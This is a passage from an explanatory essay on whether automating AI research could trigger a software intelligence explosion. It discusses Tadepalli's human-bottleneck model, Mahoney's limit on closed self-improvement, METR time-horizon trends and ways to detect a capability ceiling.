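A trillion times as much effective compute does not mean a trillion times as much intelligence. For example, with that increase, a system that has to check every combination of yes-or-no choices could handle only about 40 more choices. Ord adds that current methods rely heavily on tasks with answers a computer can check. On tasks without such answers, today's systems might level off even with unlimited computing power.

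### Work that only people can do

If AI cannot do all of the research, progress may slow long before software reaches its limits. In Tadepalli's model, capability means only the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Doing those tasks better counts as higher efficiency (output per unit of computing power), although most people would call it greater capability. The model holds the number of human researchers and the amount of hardware fixed, so any acceleration has to come from software.

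However efficient AI becomes, total research output cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here *L* is what the human researchers could produce without AI, and α is the share of tasks that AI can perform. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another, with 0 meaning not at all. If AI can perform 90% of tasks and σ is 0.5, the share left to people is 0.1 and the exponent is 2. Since 0.1² is 0.01, the cap is 100 times what people could produce on their own.

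A journey in ten equal stages works the same way. Suppose each stage takes ten hours, so the whole journey takes 100. AI then makes nine of the stages instant. Everyone who used to work on those nine can now help with the last one, so it takes one hour instead of ten. The journey is now 100 times as fast, but better AI cannot make it any faster while the last stage depends on people.

The table shows how quickly the returns to more AI labour shrink in this case.

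| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | Research output, as a multiple of human-only output |
|---|---|
| 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 93 |
| 10,000 | 99 |

The cap depends on σ, which nobody knows well. Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83, which put the cap between 10 and about 760,000 times human-only output if 90% of tasks are automated. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the cap is about 370 times human-only output.

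The cap also rises as AI learns to perform more tasks. With σ at 0.5, the cap is 4 times human-only output when AI can perform half of the tasks, and 10,000 times when it can perform 99%. The cap therefore slows research but doesn't limit how intelligent AI can become.

Without greater efficiency, automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labour across more work. If AI supplies nine times as much labour as people do, total output cannot exceed ten times what people could produce alone, even if AI can perform nearly every task.

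In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both efficiency and the cap on output. Tadepalli estimated how many times efficiency and the cap each double when research effort doubles.

| | Doublings per doubling of research effort | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
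| Cap on output | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

In 49% of the simulations, both exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns that this figure depends on which estimates went into the simulations, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. It is also so close to the threshold that a reduction of about 6% would stop the acceleration in the central case.

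Much of the uncertainty is about how quickly efficiency is rising. One of Tadepalli's sources finds that, excluding hardware improvements, the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Another finds that improvements that work equally well for small and large models together raised efficiency only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic about acceleration. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research, and they estimate the return on research effort at between 1 and 4 doublings of efficiency. They assume AI has fully automated research, whereas Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks to people. If AI can eventually take over every task, the human bottleneck disappears and only the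 other limits on progress remain.

The model leaves out some of those brakes. It includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power their experiments need. It also omits minimum generation times and any final ceiling, so when both returns exceed 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time, just as in Ord's equation with *r* above 1. The model can help explain whether progress will speed up while present trends last, but it can't show where progress would stop.

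### Can a program learn anything from itself?

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney argued that a program that keeps writing better versions of itself without any help would gain very little information. Yampolskiy reports Mahoney's result that the Kolmogorov complexity of the *n*th version grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*.

If a program rewrites itself without receiving any input, anyone who has the original and the number *n* can recreate the *n*th version. The millionth version is therefore at most about 20 bits more complex than the original, plus a small constant for the instructions. Yampolskiy concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

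The argument applies only to a program that receives no new information from outside. *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), a post on the mailing list SL4, quotes Mahoney's explanation that recursive self-improvement "does not make use of external information not available at the start". Mahoney therefore excluded machine learning, human education and evolution. AI developers train new models on new data, run experiments and learn from how people use their products, so the limit does not apply to them.

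A program can become far more capable without outside information, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. In Mahoney's sense, its games added hardly any information, because anyone with the program and its random numbers could reproduce them. But playing them turned the consequences of the rules into a form the program could use within seconds. An isolated program still can't learn some things, such as how a coin landed in another room.

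*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers a similar argument in the same way. A program can only build machines that it could also simulate, so building them would be pointless if it had unlimited time. But time is limited, and the machine may run much faster than the simulation. The post adds that most people would call it self-improvement to find a faster program that does the same job.

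Complexity is also a poor measure of useful knowledge. A program could raise its complexity by a million bits by storing the results of a million coin tosses, without getting better at anything. Mahoney's result matters more for Legg's predictors, which have to become more complex to learn every sequence up to a higher level of complexity. A closed program could raise that level by only about 20 bits in a million rounds, so it would need outside information to keep improving at a reasonable rate.

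Yampolskiy also offers a proof that a program cannot improve its abilities at all. The proof assumes that a program cannot solve a certain problem but can rewrite itself into one that can. The rewriting would then be part of how the original program solves the problem, so the original program could solve it, which contradicts the assumption. By this reasoning, a beginner who could become a chess master after ten years of study is already a master. The proof does not account for time, and the usual reason for wanting a program to improve is so that it can solve problems faster.

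His practical objections are stronger. A system that designs a successor has to test whether the successor is better, and nobody knows how to test for intelligence well above the tester's own. Bugs that do no immediate harm are hard to detect and could build up over many generations until the system fails or misjudges its successors. Developers can partly avoid these problems in fields such as mathematics, where a simple program can check a brilliant proof, but this is harder in tasks such as choosing a research project, where only a good judge can recognise good work.

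### What current trends can tell us

Tadepalli measures AI progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. On METR's software and research tasks, the horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Whitfill and colleagues attribute 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. If computing power had stayed the same, each doubling since 2023 would have taken about 285 days.

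To turn these figures into a measure of automation, Tadepalli assumes that AI can perform every research task up to a certain length and none above it. On that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If 50% of the work required people at the start, about 20% would require them after one doubling and 8% after two. But some short tasks may need judgement that AI lacks, and the estimate comes from just 96 tasks.

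Favaro and Wright at Anthropic took a more direct approach by listing the tasks. They sorted the company's research on its models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. They published only overall shares, so Tadepalli could not use their data to check the assumption about task length.

None of this reveals how far away a ceiling is. Suppose capability follows an S-curve, which Ord describes with the equation

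dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

where *K* is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without one. A doubling time of 131 days would become 132 days, which nobody could notice, since the 95% confidence interval for METR's figure runs from 107 to 161 days. On this curve, capability could reach 18% of the ceiling before the doubling time left that interval, and by then it would be less than three doublings from the top. Steady growth is therefore evidence that a ceiling is not very close, but a ceiling ten doublings away would look the same as none.

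A maximum score on a test is just as uninformative about the ceiling on intelligence. A model has scored almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, so the test can hardly record further improvement. METR's tasks have a similar limit. The longest take a person about 16 hours, and Ord notes that METR warns against using the tasks to estimate longer time horizons.

When AI systems' scores on a test level off, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the systems have reached their limit or the test can no longer measure their improvement. It helps to check whether the same systems are still improving on harder tasks.

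Researchers can also try to measure the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues, whose work Tadepalli discusses, focus on elasticities, which are the percentages by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Ord accepts that an elasticity above 1 between capability and its rate of growth is some evidence for an explosion, and that one below 1 is some evidence against it. But a measurement covers only a limited range of capability, and the relationship may change beyond that range. If the measured elasticity is close to 1, small errors could also reverse the prediction.

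Capability can grow at a rising rate without ever becoming infinite. If it grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that, many existing models would imply that it was heading for infinity. But if that pattern continued, capability would multiply by about 310 in a year and remain finite in every later month.

Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands thinking machines nearly as well as Fermi understood his nuclear reactor. As Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in stages, the number of neutrons rose and levelled off each time. Someone who had only watched the instruments might have expected the same after the next pull. Fermi understood what was happening inside the reactor, so he could announce that this time the number would keep climbing.

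Ord therefore suggests that policymakers require leading AI companies to report how long their rounds of improvement take, particularly the main stages of training. Growth can continue to accelerate if the rounds keep getting shorter, even when each one brings only a modest gain. If they stop getting shorter, growth can accelerate further only if each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last.
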